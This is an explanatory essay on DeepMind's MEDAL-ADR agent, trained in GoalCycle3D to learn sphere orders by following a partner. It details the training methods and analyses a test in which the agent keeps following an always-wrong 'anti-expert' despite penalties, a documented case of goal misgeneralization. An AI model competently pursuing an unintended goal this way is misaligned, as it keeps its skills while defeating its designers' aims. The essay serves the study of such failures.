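# Cultural transmission agents that follow a misleading partner

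## The sphere-visiting task and the partner that knows the answer

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a software agent to move around a simulated three-dimensional world and visit coloured spheres in a particular order. The agent wasn't told the order, but could find it by trial and error or by watching a partner, another player who already knew it. The agent became very good at watching. After training, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replaced the partner with an "anti-expert", a scripted player that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent lost points for visiting wrong spheres and received each penalty as an input, but it kept following the anti-expert. It would usually have scored 0 or 1 by doing nothing or moving at random.

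In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (2022), Shah, Krakovna and colleagues describe this as a failure they did not design, in an agent from DeepMind's earlier work on cultural transmission. Cultural transmission means picking up a behaviour from another agent in real time and keeping it after that agent has gone. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) first described the agent and named it MEDAL-ADR, after the ingredients of its training.

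Shah and colleagues present the case as an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a system trained on correct feedback stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. In specification gaming, the feedback is wrong. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, give the example of a robot arm that was rewarded for the height of a red Lego block's bottom face and flipped the block over instead of stacking it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the same distinction between an incorrect specification and an underspecified one, which several goals fit equally well during training. The distinction is a little blurry because Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the specification, so a training world without bad partners might itself be a flawed specification in their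 sense.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

DeepMind trained the agent by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by acting and receiving a numerical score, the reward. Murphy (2024) describes the basic loop in *Reinforcement Learning*. The agent passes its internal state to its policy, the rule that picks the next action. The environment returns a new observation, the agent updates its internal state, and the loop repeats. In MEDAL-ADR the policy is a neural network, and each action is a small movement forwards or sideways, a turn, a jump or a crouch.

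Play comes in episodes. Here an episode lasts 1,800 time steps, after which the agent starts again at a random place with its memory cleared. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over an episode, which the supplement to *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission* writes in the standard way, as a sum in which later rewards count for less:

V = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

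Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over all random outcomes. The team set the discount factor γ to 0.99387, so a point earned about 113 steps from now counts half as much as a point earned now.

During training, an algorithm uses rewards to adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that actions expected to earn more reward become more likely. During testing, the weights stay fixed and reward is just another input. A penalty can then change what the agent does next only if the network already contains some way of responding to penalties.

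A network with frozen weights can still adapt within an episode, because its memory carries information from one step to the next. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* shows an episode in which the agent starts in a world outside its training set, finds a human player, and follows that player through the spheres. After the human disappears, the agent visits them in the same order from memory.

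### The rules of GoalCycle3D

The environment, GoalCycle3D, is a square patch of bumpy ground between 16 and 37 metres on a side. The player has to go round upright obstacles and jump, or occasionally crouch, to get past flat ones. The spheres are about six metres across in a 32-metre world. Their positions and correct order are randomised at the start of each episode. Their colours are also random, so they give no hint about the order.

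The order is a cycle. After the last sphere comes the first again, and a player can keep going round until the episode ends. Either direction counts, so if red, blue, green, yellow is correct, then yellow, green, blue, red is correct as well. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, give the scoring:

- The first sphere a player enters in an episode earns +1, whichever sphere it is.
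- Each later sphere earns +1 if it is the correct next one, given the spheres entered before it.
- A wrong sphere costs 1 point, and play continues as if that sphere were the first.
- Re-entering the sphere just left earns 0.

The third rule makes mistakes easy to recover from. The sphere where a player has just taken a penalty has two neighbours in the cycle, one in each direction, and the player can earn a point by moving to either of them, without first returning to where the order broke.

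A player who repeats only part of the cycle scores much lower than one who completes it. The team tested this with a scripted player on flat ground with five spheres. Going round all five earned 23.5 points on average, while repeating four of them earned 12.6, repeating three earned 8.3, and going back and forth between two earned 1.2.

### The odds of guessing, and why an expert is worth watching

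There are n! sequences in which a player can visit n spheres once each. A cycle has no fixed starting point, though, so n of those sequences describe the same cycle, which leaves n!/n = (n−1)! distinct ones. The game rewards two of them, the chosen order and its reverse. The chance of picking a correct order blindly is therefore

2 / (n−1)!

With four spheres, 2 of the 6 possible orders are correct, or 1 in 3. With five, the share is 2 in 24, or 1 in 12, and with six it is 1 in 60. The team always used at least four spheres. With three, every order would be correct and there would be nothing to find out.

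The same figure can be calculated one choice at a time, which shows that the third choice is the hardest. With five spheres, any first choice is correct. Two of the remaining four are neighbours of the first, so a random second choice is right half the time. A correct second choice also sets the direction of travel, so only one of the three unvisited spheres is right for the third, and a random guess there loses a third of a point on average. The fourth choice is between two spheres, and only one sphere is left for the fifth, so the chance of guessing the whole order is 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12.

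This is not much of an obstacle for a player that can reason about its mistakes. With four spheres, each sphere has two neighbours and one opposite. Suppose the player starts at red, tries blue and loses a point. Blue must then be opposite red, with the other two spheres between them, so the player knows the whole cycle. Such a player never needs to lose more than one point, in a game where the scripted player averaged about 20. Five spheres are harder because there are twelve possible cycles, ignoring direction, but wrong moves still rule some out.

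A network that starts training with random weights can't reason this way. It enters many wrong spheres, and it can learn that spheres are bad long before it learns that they have an order. When Bhoopchand and colleagues trained an agent alone on five-sphere games, it learned to avoid the spheres altogether and scored nothing. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020) had reported a similar result in GoalCycle, the two-dimensional game on which GoalCycle3D is based. The penalty for a wrong goal was 1.5 points, and every agent trained alone learned to enter one goal for the guaranteed point and then stop.

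In this game, an expert is a partner that has the correct order and visits the spheres in that order. Its path shows other agents the order, which they would otherwise incur penalties to discover. An agent that follows the expert collects points from the start. The demonstration is valuable because of the penalty. When Ndousse and colleagues removed it, their agents did not learn to rely on others at all.

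The hidden order matters just as much. The supplement to *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission* gives a short argument for this. If the agent could observe everything that determines its reward, and could store a separate value for each possible situation, the expert's movements would give it no new information. There would then be no reason for reinforcement learning to make its behaviour depend on them. Copying can increase the agent's reward in GoalCycle3D because the partner's path carries information that the agent cannot get just by looking at the spheres.

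### The scripted expert, and what the agent can perceive

The expert used in training is a bot whose fixed script contains the correct order of the spheres. It plots a route to the next sphere with a navigation tool built into the game engine, and jumps or crouches when it bumps into a low obstacle. These rules are rough, so the bot does not always take the shortest path. It also heads for the centre of each sphere, although touching the edge is enough to score, so an agent that has learned the order can in principle beat it.

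Each player's reward depends only on the spheres that player enters, so the agent earns nothing for staying near the expert bot. The bot does not actively teach the agent either. If the agent developed a habit of following the bot, it was because the bot led it to the correct spheres during training.

The agent observes the world through simulated LIDAR, which measures distance by sending out rays. A grid of 14 by 14 rays covers all directions around the agent. Each ray returns the distance to the first thing it hits, the kind of thing it is (an upright obstacle, a flat one, a sphere, another player or the ground), and its colour if it is a sphere. Rays do not pass through anything, so the agent cannot see a partner that is behind a sphere.

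The network's other input is a single number, the reward from the previous time step. The agent could "see" its score falling in the sense that when it entered a wrong sphere, it received a −1 one step later, through the same input that had carried its rewards in training.

The agent's network receives neither the correct order nor any information about its partner's score. Humans who play GoalCycle3D see each player's current score in a box floating above that player, but the agent's LIDAR doesn't show it. In this respect the game is harder than its two-dimensional predecessor, where Ndousse and colleagues had players shift from red towards blue as they earned points and return to red after a penalty, so an agent could judge a partner by its color. In GoalCycle3D, an agent can't distinguish an expert from an anti-expert using a single LIDAR reading, because both appear simply as another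 player.

The agent can tell a good partner from a bad one by the reward it receives after copying a move. The first sphere earns +1 no matter who led the way, so the earliest sign of a bad partner is the penalty at the second sphere. Shah and colleagues would have wanted the agent to follow the anti-expert to the first two spheres, take the −1, and explore for itself from then on.

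## How training taught the agent to follow

Like MEDAL-ADR, agents in two earlier projects learned to follow a partner without earning any reward for it. Those projects used simpler, two-dimensional worlds, and DeepMind's team borrowed from both.

### Earlier agents that learned by watching

In *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, Borsa, Munos and colleagues (2017) put a learning agent and a teacher in a grid of rooms. The reward was in a corner of one of the rooms, and the teacher always knew where. The learner earned the reward only by getting there itself. When it could see the whole map and the goal, it ended up doing equally well with or without the teacher. When the researchers hid the goal, the learner began to use the teacher's movements and needed fewer steps than a learner on its own. When it could see only its immediate surroundings, it learned to look for the teacher,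 get as close as possible and follow it to the goal. Following the teacher also worked in a nine-room world the learner had never seen.

The learner depended on its teacher, though. Without the teacher, it went to a goal if it could see one, and otherwise waited in its starting room. Borsa and colleagues fixed this by raising the probability of hiding the teacher from 25% to 100% during training, until the learner could find the goals alone. They left open how good a teacher has to be for this to work.

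Ndousse and colleagues had more trouble in GoalCycle, the two-dimensional forerunner of GoalCycle3D. Even with experts present, a standard algorithm learned only to enter one goal and stop, as agents trained alone did. They explained the failure by looking at how a policy-gradient algorithm, a common kind of reinforcement learning, changes a network's weights:

weight change ∝ Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Rₜ

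Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave to the agent's action at step t, ∇log π is the change in the weights that would make that action more likely, and Rₜ is the reward the agent collected afterwards. If the agent earns nothing in an episode, every term in the sum is zero and its weights don't change, even if it watched an expert do something useful.

To fix this, they added an auxiliary loss, a training objective alongside the reward. The network had to predict its next observation from the current one and its own action. Because its observations included experts, predicting well required some ability to anticipate where an expert would go next. With this addition, most training runs produced agents that outscored the experts they had learned from. Less skilled experts also helped, but only one run in five then produced an agent that outscored them.

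The experts in that project had to find the order of the goals in each episode and incurred some penalties along the way, so the learners trained with partners that made mistakes early in an episode and became reliable later. The learners came to wait until an expert had finished experimenting before they followed it. In GoalCycle3D, by contrast, the expert bot is right from its first move, so an agent that waits to see how well the bot does loses time.

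Ndousse and colleagues also saw an agent become dependent on experts. It could at first solve the game alone, but after about 500,000 episodes with experts, it had largely stopped exploring when no expert was present. When they made 75% of the episodes solo, the agent became good at playing both alone and with experts. However, neither project produced an agent that could watch a demonstration and repeat it later in the same episode. DeepMind's team wanted this ability, and several of MEDAL-ADR's components are meant to produce it.

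### The network and its memory

At each time step, the first layers of MEDAL-ADR's network compress the LIDAR reading and the previous reward into a list of numbers. These go into an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that combines each new input with a state it has kept from the step before. Learned gates control how much of the old state it keeps and how much of the new input it adds. The LSTM has 512 units, and Bhoopchand and colleagues call its output the agent's belief. Anything the agent retains about an earlier part of the episode, such as the order in which the expert visited the spheres, has to be stored in the LSTM.

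Three smaller networks, called heads, take the belief as input. The policy head selects the next action. The value head estimates how much reward is still to come. The prediction head estimates where the partner is, and is used only during training.

The team trained the LSTM on stretches of 800 steps, each a little under half of an episode. Within a stretch, the training algorithm can connect a reward with something the agent observed hundreds of steps earlier, and adjust the gates so that the memory keeps that kind of information.

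### How MPO changes the policy

The agent learns its policy from rewards using maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO), an actor-critic algorithm. The policy is the actor, and a second learned function, the critic, evaluates its actions by estimating Q(s, a), the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then continues with its current policy.

Training alternates between improving the critic and improving the policy. To improve the critic, MPO compares its estimates with the rewards in recorded play. To improve the policy, it takes a situation from that recorded play, draws 100 possible actions from the current policy, and asks the critic for an estimate of each one. Every action then gets a weight:

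q(s, a) = exp( Q(s, a) / η ) / Z

Z scales the weights so that they add up to 1. The temperature η determines how strongly the algorithm favours the best actions. The team started it at 0.325, which gives an action about 22 times the weight of one whose estimate is one point lower, since e^(1/0.325) ≈ 22. MPO then adjusts the policy to make the heavily weighted actions more likely, but limits how far the policy can move in a single update because the critic may be wrong.

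The estimates in this procedure depend on rewards, which depend on spheres. No part of the procedure refers to the expert. Bhoopchand and colleagues say that the agent can learn to imitate only by connecting copying the expert with higher expected reward.

In a five-sphere game, an agent that has two spheres right and guesses the third at random loses a third of a point on average. If it instead follows the expert into the third sphere, it gains a whole point. Early in training, the agent moves more or less at random and sometimes follows the expert by accident. The critic can then learn that heading where the partner is heading tends to earn reward, and MPO makes such actions more likely. But this works only if the network represents the partner's position, and it did not learn to do that from reward alone.

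### The attention loss

For this reason the team added its own auxiliary loss, the attention loss, which is narrower than the one Ndousse and colleagues used. The network only has to predict the other player's current position relative to the agent, rather than the whole next observation.

The correct answer comes from a special sensor in the simulation, which reports the partner's relative position along three axes. The agent never receives this reading as an input. The prediction head takes the belief and the agent's current action, passes them through two small layers, and outputs three coordinates. The loss is the total distance between prediction and truth:

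attention loss = |x̂ − x| + |ŷ − y| + |ẑ − z|

The symbols with hats are the predictions. When the expert is out of sight, the team sets the loss to zero. Otherwise training minimises this quantity together with MPO's own loss:

total loss = MPO loss + 10 × attention loss

The weight of 10 came from trial runs. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* reports that agents with a higher weight in those runs paid more attention to the expert and became better at learning from it. The two losses are in different units, so a weight of 10 doesn't mean "ten times as important as reward". The team also tried having the agent predict past and future positions, but predicting the present position worked best.

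To predict a partner's position from LIDAR, the network has to represent the partner in its memory. Bhoopchand and colleagues checked for this representation by training a probe, a simple classifier, to detect from the agent's memory whether the expert was present. The probe was accurate for agents trained with the attention loss and much less accurate for an agent trained without it.

The attention loss makes the partner's position one of the easiest things for the policy to use, but it does not reward the agent for following its partner or being near it. An agent could minimise the loss while standing still at the other end of the world, as long as it tracked the partner's position. It is debatable whether a loss like this is part of the task's specification.

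### Expert dropout within an episode

An agent that can always see an expert doesn't need to remember anything. Borsa and colleagues had hidden the teacher more often as training went on, and Ndousse and colleagues had mixed in solo episodes. DeepMind's team made the expert disappear and reappear within a single episode.

At every time step, the expert switched between visible and hidden with a small probability p. While it was hidden, the agent's LIDAR did not detect it. At the start of training p was 20/1800, so the expert switched 20 times in an average episode, and the average stretch with or without it lasted 90 steps. Later the curriculum widened the range to between 2 and 40 switches per episode on average, with average stretches of 900 down to 45 steps.

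When the expert vanishes, the spheres keep their positions and order, and the agent can still score points from them. An agent that has remembered the order can therefore keep scoring during the gaps, while one that only follows scores nothing. Dropout thus encourages the agent to remember the order without a separate reward for doing so.

### The CT metric

The agent's score alone can't show whether it is learning from the expert, because a high score might also come from working out the order independently. The team therefore measured cultural transmission with three episodes of the same task. The expert is visible throughout the full episode, for only the first half of the half episode, and not at all in the solo episode. If F, H and S are the agent's scores in the full, half and solo episodes, and E is the expert's own score, then

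CT = ½ · (F − S)/E + ½ · (H − S)/E

Each fraction is the agent's gain from having an expert, as a share of what the expert itself scores. The landmark values follow directly:

- An independent agent scores about the same in all three episodes. Then F − S and H − S are both about 0, and **CT ≈ 0**.
- A pure follower matches the expert when it is there and scores nothing when it isn't. Then F = E, H = E/2 and S = 0, which gives ½ · 1 + ½ · ½, so **CT = 0.75**.
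- An agent that follows and then remembers matches the expert in both episodes that include one, but still can't solve the task alone. Then F = H = E and S = 0, and **CT = 1**.

The metric is fairly coarse. An agent that scores nothing in any episode gets 0, and so does an excellent independent one. An agent with F = 0.8E, H = 0.7E and S = 0 gets ½ · 0.8 + ½ · 0.7 = 0.75. This is the same value a perfect follower with no memory gets, although the first agent follows less well and remembers something. The team looked at recall separately for this reason.

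There is another property that matters more for what came later. Rearranged, the formula is

CT = (F + H)/2E − S/E

so every point the agent can earn alone lowers its CT. Suppose an agent copies perfectly and remembers perfectly, but can also get half the expert's score without any help. Its CT is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, well below that of an agent that can only follow. A high CT indicates that an agent gains a lot from experts and can do little without them.

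### Four phases in a simple world

Bhoopchand and colleagues first trained an agent without the ADR curriculum, in four-sphere games on flat, empty ground. (The world was 20 metres square according to the journal article and 16 according to the preprint.) This agent had memory, an expert with dropout, and the attention loss. The researchers divide the agent's training into four phases.

**Exploring.** The agent learns to move and to make sense of its LIDAR. Its score hardly improves.

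**Following.** The agent discovers that it can earn points by going where the expert goes. CT climbs to 0.75, the value for pure following.

The agent remembers the right order of the spheres and keeps following it while the expert is hidden. CT approaches 1 and the score keeps rising, because the agent now earns points during these gaps too.

**Becoming independent.** CT falls back towards 0 because the agent no longer needs the expert bot, but the score keeps rising. The agent tries spheres, uses the results to infer the correct cycle, and then goes round it faster than the bot.

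The fourth phase is surprising because the same reinforcement learning algorithm had failed so badly when the agent trained alone. Bhoopchand and colleagues think that social learning prepared the agent to experiment. A follower collects points from spheres, so before it starts to experiment, it has already learned that they are worth visiting and that they have a repeating order. I expect this to help a great deal, but the comparison is not quite like for like, because the reported solo failures come from five-sphere games, which are much harder to solve by trial and error than four-sphere ones.

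In its fourth phase, the agent learned to do something close to what Shah and colleagues later wished MEDAL-ADR had done with the anti-expert. But MEDAL-ADR came from a different training run, so this is at best indirect evidence about its abilities.

### ADR and the avoidance of independence

The team deliberately avoided the fourth phase, although its behaviour was interesting. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* gives the reason as "expediency". The project was about cultural transmission, and the team wanted an agent that was very good at it across many kinds of world. Such an agent could be trained further to experiment independently later.

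To keep the agent out of the fourth phase, the tasks had to be hard enough that it always did better by learning from the expert than by working alone. The expert had to keep an advantage in information. But if the tasks were too hard, the agent would never learn to follow. The team used automatic domain randomisation to keep the tasks in a "Goldilocks zone" between too easy and too hard.

OpenAI had earlier used ADR to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. The idea is to draw each training task at random from a range of possible tasks, and to widen the range as the agent improves. In MEDAL-ADR's main training run, the curriculum controlled seven parameters:

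- the size of the world
- the density of upright obstacles
- the density of flat obstacles
- the height of the bumps in the ground
- the frequency of the bumps
- the speed of the expert bot
- the probability that the expert appears or disappears at each step

Each parameter has a lower and an upper limit. To decide whether to move a limit, the system runs some tasks with that parameter set exactly at the limit and averages the agent's CT on them. For an upper limit U and a fixed step size Δ, the rule is

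- U becomes U + Δ if the average CT is above 0.85
- U becomes U − Δ if the average CT is below 0.75
- U stays the same if the average CT is in between

Lower limits move the opposite way. World size, for example, started at 20 metres and could grow in 1-metre steps to 32. The agent the team chose to analyse had trained on worlds of 20 to 26 metres.

OpenAI's version used the agent's score to move the limits. That would have been awkward here because even a perfect player scores less in a larger world, where the spheres are further apart. CT avoids this problem by dividing the agent's score by the expert's.

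The team tested the idea in a simpler run in which ADR controlled only the size of the world, with a single threshold of 0.8 for enlarging it. The agent went through the exploring, following and remembering phases as before. The worlds then grew from 16 metres to 37, and Bhoopchand and colleagues report that this time the agent did not enter the fourth phase. Its CT stayed above 0.7 to the end.

The rule makes tasks easier when CT is low, which happens both when an agent is struggling and when it no longer needs its expert. Easier tasks wouldn't hinder an independent agent, so the rule doesn't directly discourage independence. ADR seems to have worked because of its timing. The agent reached the remembering phase first, its CT rose, and the tasks became harder before it had learned to do without the expert.

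The choice of game probably helped too. MEDAL-ADR trained on the harder five-sphere games, never on four.

Because the task ranges went up and down during training, the team also needed a rule for choosing which saved version of the agent to analyse. The rule required an average training CT of at least 0.80 and sufficiently wide task ranges. By the formula above, an agent that never outscores the expert can reach 0.80 only if its solo score is at most a fifth of the expert's. So the curriculum and the selection rule both favoured an agent that relied on its partner.

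### Removing one ingredient at a time

Bhoopchand and colleagues used ablation to find out which ingredients were necessary, training versions of the agent with ingredients removed. They trained each version 10 times from different random seeds and averaged the results. They tested the effects of the expert, memory, attention loss and dropout without ADR, using five-sphere games in small, nearly empty worlds. They tested the effect of ADR in larger worlds with obstacles.

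| What the team changed | Result |
|---|---|
| No expert | Score of 0; the agent avoids the spheres |
| No memory | Score of 0 |
| No attention loss | Score of 0; the agent ignores the expert |
| No dropout (expert always visible) | Faster learning at first, but lower CT and no recall |
| No ADR, hardest tasks from the start | Almost no learning |
| No ADR, tasks drawn evenly from the whole range | About half the CT of the full agent |

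The agents without an expert had memory and used the same MPO algorithm, so in principle they could have learned to experiment. But MPO explores by trying variations on what the policy already does, and small variations in movement are a poor way to discover that the spheres have a hidden cyclic order. Once these agents had learned to avoid the spheres, they could no longer learn about the order.

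The team removed the memory by replacing the LSTM with an ordinary network of the same size that has no connection from one step to the next. Even following is hard for such an agent, because a single LIDAR reading does not show which way the partner is moving or which sphere it has just left, and a partner behind a sphere is invisible.

I think the result for the attention loss is the most striking. Agents trained without this loss had an expert showing them the answer, but they learned no more than if it had been absent. According to Bhoopchand and colleagues, they treated the expert as background noise. Following here required both an incentive to follow and a loss that forced the network to keep track of its partner.

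An agent trained without dropout learned to follow, and early in training it collected more points than the standard agent, MEDAL-ADR, because its expert never left. The team let both agents watch an expert for 900 steps and then play on alone in the same world. Once the expert left, the score of the agent trained without dropout collapsed. MEDAL-ADR kept scoring well for several more periods of 900 steps, even though no training episode had lasted longer than 1,800 steps in total.

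The last two rows of the table show that variety was not enough without the right order of difficulty. Agents that started in the hardest worlds barely learned to play. Those given a mix of easy and hard worlds from the start learned something, but *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* describes the result as competitive only on some tasks.

These experiments show what was needed to train an agent that follows and remembers in GoalCycle3D with this algorithm. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest that the attention loss might be unnecessary in a simpler environment or with a more powerful learning algorithm.

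### The scale of training, and what it left out

The main run lasted more than 300 hours at about 4 million steps an hour, for a total of at least 1.2 billion steps, or about 670,000 episodes. The algorithm reused the data from each step 55 times on average. For roughly the first 100 hours, the tasks stayed small and simple while the agent learned to follow. When ADR began to widen the task ranges, the agent's performance on held-out test games dipped, and ADR stopped widening them until performance recovered at around 150 hours. By the end, the agent's CT score had reached 0.85 on four-sphere test games in which the expert was a recording of a human player.

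By then the agent took its route from the expert bot. A correct cycle can go in either of two directions, and the bot demonstrates only one. In 1,000 trials, every correct cycle the agent completed went in the direction it had been shown. If the agent had only become better at finding the order for itself, it should have gone the other way in some of them.

During training, the agent never received a point for following the expert. But while the expert was visible, a policy of following it led to much the same movements and the same score as visiting the spheres in the correct order.

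In training, following the expert always meant going to the right spheres, so the agent never had to tell the two apart. ADR varied how fast the expert moved and how often it disappeared, but none of its seven parameters controlled whether the expert went to the right sphere. Bhoopchand and colleagues describe the resulting tasks as decreasing in "expert reliability", but the expert became less reliable only in that it was present less often. DeepMind's summary of the project, also titled *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, says that the bot "always enters goals in the correct sequence", although its routes between the spheres were imperfect.

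The agent was penalised during training, probably a great many times early on. This happened when it wandered into a sphere on its own or misremembered the order. It could also happen when the agent joined the expert partway round. If the agent had just entered one sphere and the expert was heading for another that was not next to it in the cycle, following the expert lost the agent a point, but continuing to follow earned points from the next sphere onwards. No penalty in training came from the partner being wrong, and when an expert was in view, the way to start scoring again was to follow it.

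## The test with a partner that is always wrong

Edward Hughes, who helped manage the DeepMind team that built MEDAL-ADR, told Shah and colleagues that the agent would follow a bad partner, which the team had not intended. They thank him for this in their paper. By March 2022, the team had described the problem in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, which lists it among the agent's limitations, calls it "objective misgeneralisation", and cites the paper by Shah and colleagues as still to appear. The evidence then was a few plots of single episodes, including runs in which the partner became wrong midway or left after a wrong demonstration. Shah and colleagues later tested the agent over many episodes and published the results that October.

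Shah and colleagues describe the case as one they found "in the wild", whereas they designed many of their other examples to fail. In one of these, they trained an agent in games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always around and shields were useful. They then let it play for 200 steps, which was often long enough for it to destroy all the monsters, and it kept collecting shields it no longer needed. They point out that examples built to fail provide little information about how often goal misgeneralization happens in practice.

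MEDAL-ADR is somewhat better evidence on that question because its makers had a different purpose, but we can't estimate a rate from one case. Its training also favoured relying on a partner. Bhoopchand and colleagues call the failure "unsurprising" because the agent had encountered only near-perfect experts.

### Three partners in the same kind of world

Shah and colleagues paired the trained agent in turn with the expert, the anti-expert and a third scripted partner that behaved randomly. The random partner let them compare a partner that misleads with one that merely has nothing to teach.

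Every game had five spheres in a world 32 metres square, with randomly placed upright and flat obstacles. The researchers switched off expert dropout, so the partner stayed visible for the whole episode. They ran each pairing with 100 random seeds, the starting numbers that determine the simulation's random choices, and averaged the scores.

Each average has a 95% confidence interval, calculated by bootstrapping. This method draws 100 scores at random from the 100 recorded ones, allowing repeats, and takes their mean. It does this many times, and the interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the means. A narrow interval indicates that the average doesn't depend much on which games were sampled.

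The interval does not cover differences between trained agents, because there was only one. Shah and colleagues note that when several behaviours fit the training data equally well, which one training produces depends partly on chance, such as the network's random initial weights. Bhoopchand and colleagues trained each version ten times in their ablation experiments. Without a similar set of agents to pair with the anti-expert, it is hard to say whether a second training run would have produced an agent that followed the anti-expert as persistently.

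Besides the partner's reliability, the test changed how long the partner stayed and the size of the world. The partner in the test never left, whereas the expert in training usually came and went within an episode and stayed throughout only in the occasional episodes that the team ran to measure CT. The agent that the original paper analyses had trained in worlds of 20 to 26 metres. The test used a 32-metre world, which has about one and a half times the area of a 26-metre one.

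The pairing with the expert controls for both changes, since it used the same large worlds and a partner that was always visible. According to the page of videos that Shah and colleagues published, the agent did about as well as the expert there. Neither change stopped the agent from scoring, which leaves the partner's choice of spheres as the cause of the result with the partner that is always wrong.

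The agent kept following the anti-expert and did far worse than a random policy. Shah and colleagues picked the episodes in the published videos of this at random, so the videos are a fair sample. For several of their other examples, they lead with videos they label as cherry-picked.

### How the penalties add up

The scoring rules make it easy to calculate what a perfect follower would lose. Suppose it enters V spheres in an episode, always the one its partner has chosen. Behind an expert, every visit earns a point:

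score behind an expert = V

Behind an anti-expert, the first visit still earns a point, because the first sphere always does. Each of the other V − 1 visits costs one:

score behind an anti-expert = 1 − (V − 1) = 2 − V

A scripted player averaged 23.5 points on flat, empty ground in a 32-metre world with five spheres. Its score equalled its number of visits, so 23 is a realistic value for V. With 23 visits, a perfect follower of an expert scores 23, and a perfect follower of an anti-expert scores 2 − 23 = −21. The two followers move equally well, but their scores differ by 44 points.

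These figures are an illustration, not test results. The test worlds had obstacles, which slow both players down, and the agent may not have followed its partner into every sphere. Fewer visits would bring both scores closer to zero. With 15 visits, for example, the scores would be 15 and −13.

In the illustration, the follower has 1 point after the first sphere, 0 after the second and −1 after the third. Each visit takes about 78 of the episode's 1,800 steps, so its total falls below zero around step 235. If it stood still from then on, it would finish with −1, but it keeps following and loses another 20 points in the more than 1,500 steps that remain.

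### A failure that takes skill

Shah and colleagues compare the agent with one that makes random movements and usually scores 0 or 1. An agent moving without any plan presumably seldom reaches a second sphere, so it has little opportunity to lose points.

A more demanding comparison is a player that walks competently from sphere to sphere but picks each one at random from the other four. Just after its first sphere, or after a penalty, two of the four are correct, so its next visit scores 0 points on average. After a correct move, the direction of travel is fixed and only one of the four is correct, so its next visit scores ¼ − ¾ = −½ on average.

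Let p be the share of its choices that it makes with the direction fixed. A choice leads to a fixed direction half the time if the direction was open before, and a quarter of the time if it was fixed already. In the long run, then,

p = ½(1 − p) + ¼p, which gives p = 2/5

The average visit is worth 2/5 × (−½) = −1/5 of a point. This player would start with the guaranteed point and finish with about −3 after 23 visits. An agent that followed a partner choosing spheres this blindly would do equally badly.

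In the illustration, an agent that moves between the spheres competently without knowing the order loses a few points, and one that follows the anti-expert loses about 18 more. Blind choices are sometimes right, but a follower of the anti-expert never gets a choice right after the first, because its partner has the information needed to avoid every correct sphere.

Shah and colleagues also made the agent fail in a different way, by flipping its observations vertically without changing the game. The agent got stuck at one spot near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. They call this capability misgeneralization because the agent's ability to act in the world did not carry over to the new situation.

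The flipped-observation and anti-expert tests used the same network. With flipped observations, it could no longer get around, but with the anti-expert it still found its way past obstacles and followed its moving partner from sphere to sphere. The agent lost fewer points when it couldn't get around, because a player in GoalCycle3D loses points only by reaching and entering spheres. An agent stuck in one place can't run up a large loss, while a score like −21 takes 23 successful journeys.

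This rules out one simple explanation of the result, that an unfamiliar partner confused the agent and it could no longer act competently. It also shows why Shah and colleagues worry more about goal misgeneralization than about other failures to generalize, since a system that keeps its skills can do more damage.

### What the agent could have worked out

The agent received its penalties as an input, so, as Shah and colleagues remark, it could in principle have easily detected that it was going to the wrong places. In a five-sphere game, the penalties even contain enough information to recover the whole order.

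Five spheres form 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs. If the spheres are placed at the corners of a regular pentagon in the correct order, the five sides join neighbours in the cycle and are the right pairs. The other five pairs are the diagonals, which form a five-pointed star. You can draw this star without lifting the pen, so the wrong pairs also make a single cycle through all the spheres.

A partner that is always wrong can move only along the lines of the star. From each sphere, it can either go back to the one it came from or continue to the next. Shah and colleagues call the anti-expert's order "pessimal" (the worst possible), but both choices lose a point, so the description fits either. If the partner always continues, it traces the entire star in five moves. If it sometimes doubles back, it takes longer, and if it only went back and forth between two spheres, a follower would learn about just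 one wrong pair.

In ordinary play, a penalty may mean either that two spheres are not neighbours, or that they are neighbours and the player has gone back the way it came. This ambiguity disappears when the player follows an anti-expert. After each penalty, either neighbour of the sphere just entered would be correct next, so a second penalty in a row means that the last two spheres entered are not neighbours.

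Suppose the correct order is red, blue, green, yellow, purple, and the anti-expert starts at red and always moves on. Ignoring direction, twelve cycles are possible at the start. The table shows the moves of an agent that goes everywhere its partner goes.

| Visit | Sphere | Reward | Total score | Cycles still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | +1 | 1 | 12 |
| 2 | Green | −1 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | Purple | −1 | −1 | 2 |
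| 4 | Blue | −1 | −2 | 1 |

Three penalties are enough to work out the correct order. The agent has lost a point between red and green, between green and purple, and between purple and blue. Each sphere has exactly two neighbours among the other four. Green's can't be red or purple, so they must be blue and yellow. Purple's can't be green or blue, so they must be red and yellow. The cycle is therefore blue, green, yellow, purple, red, and back to blue. This is the correct order, starting from a different sphere.

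An agent that had made this deduction could ignore its partner from the fourth sphere onwards and earn a point at every visit. Over 23 visits it would score −2 for the first four and 19 for the rest, a total of 17, which is only six points less than it would have scored by following an expert.

An agent that has seen the anti-expert complete a round, and has reason to think that this partner is always wrong, can work out the correct order even more directly by taking every second sphere of that round. The anti-expert's round is red, green, purple, blue, yellow, so every second sphere gives red, purple, yellow, green, blue, which is the correct cycle in reverse. In a five-sphere game, an anti-expert's completed round therefore reveals as much about the order as an expert's does.

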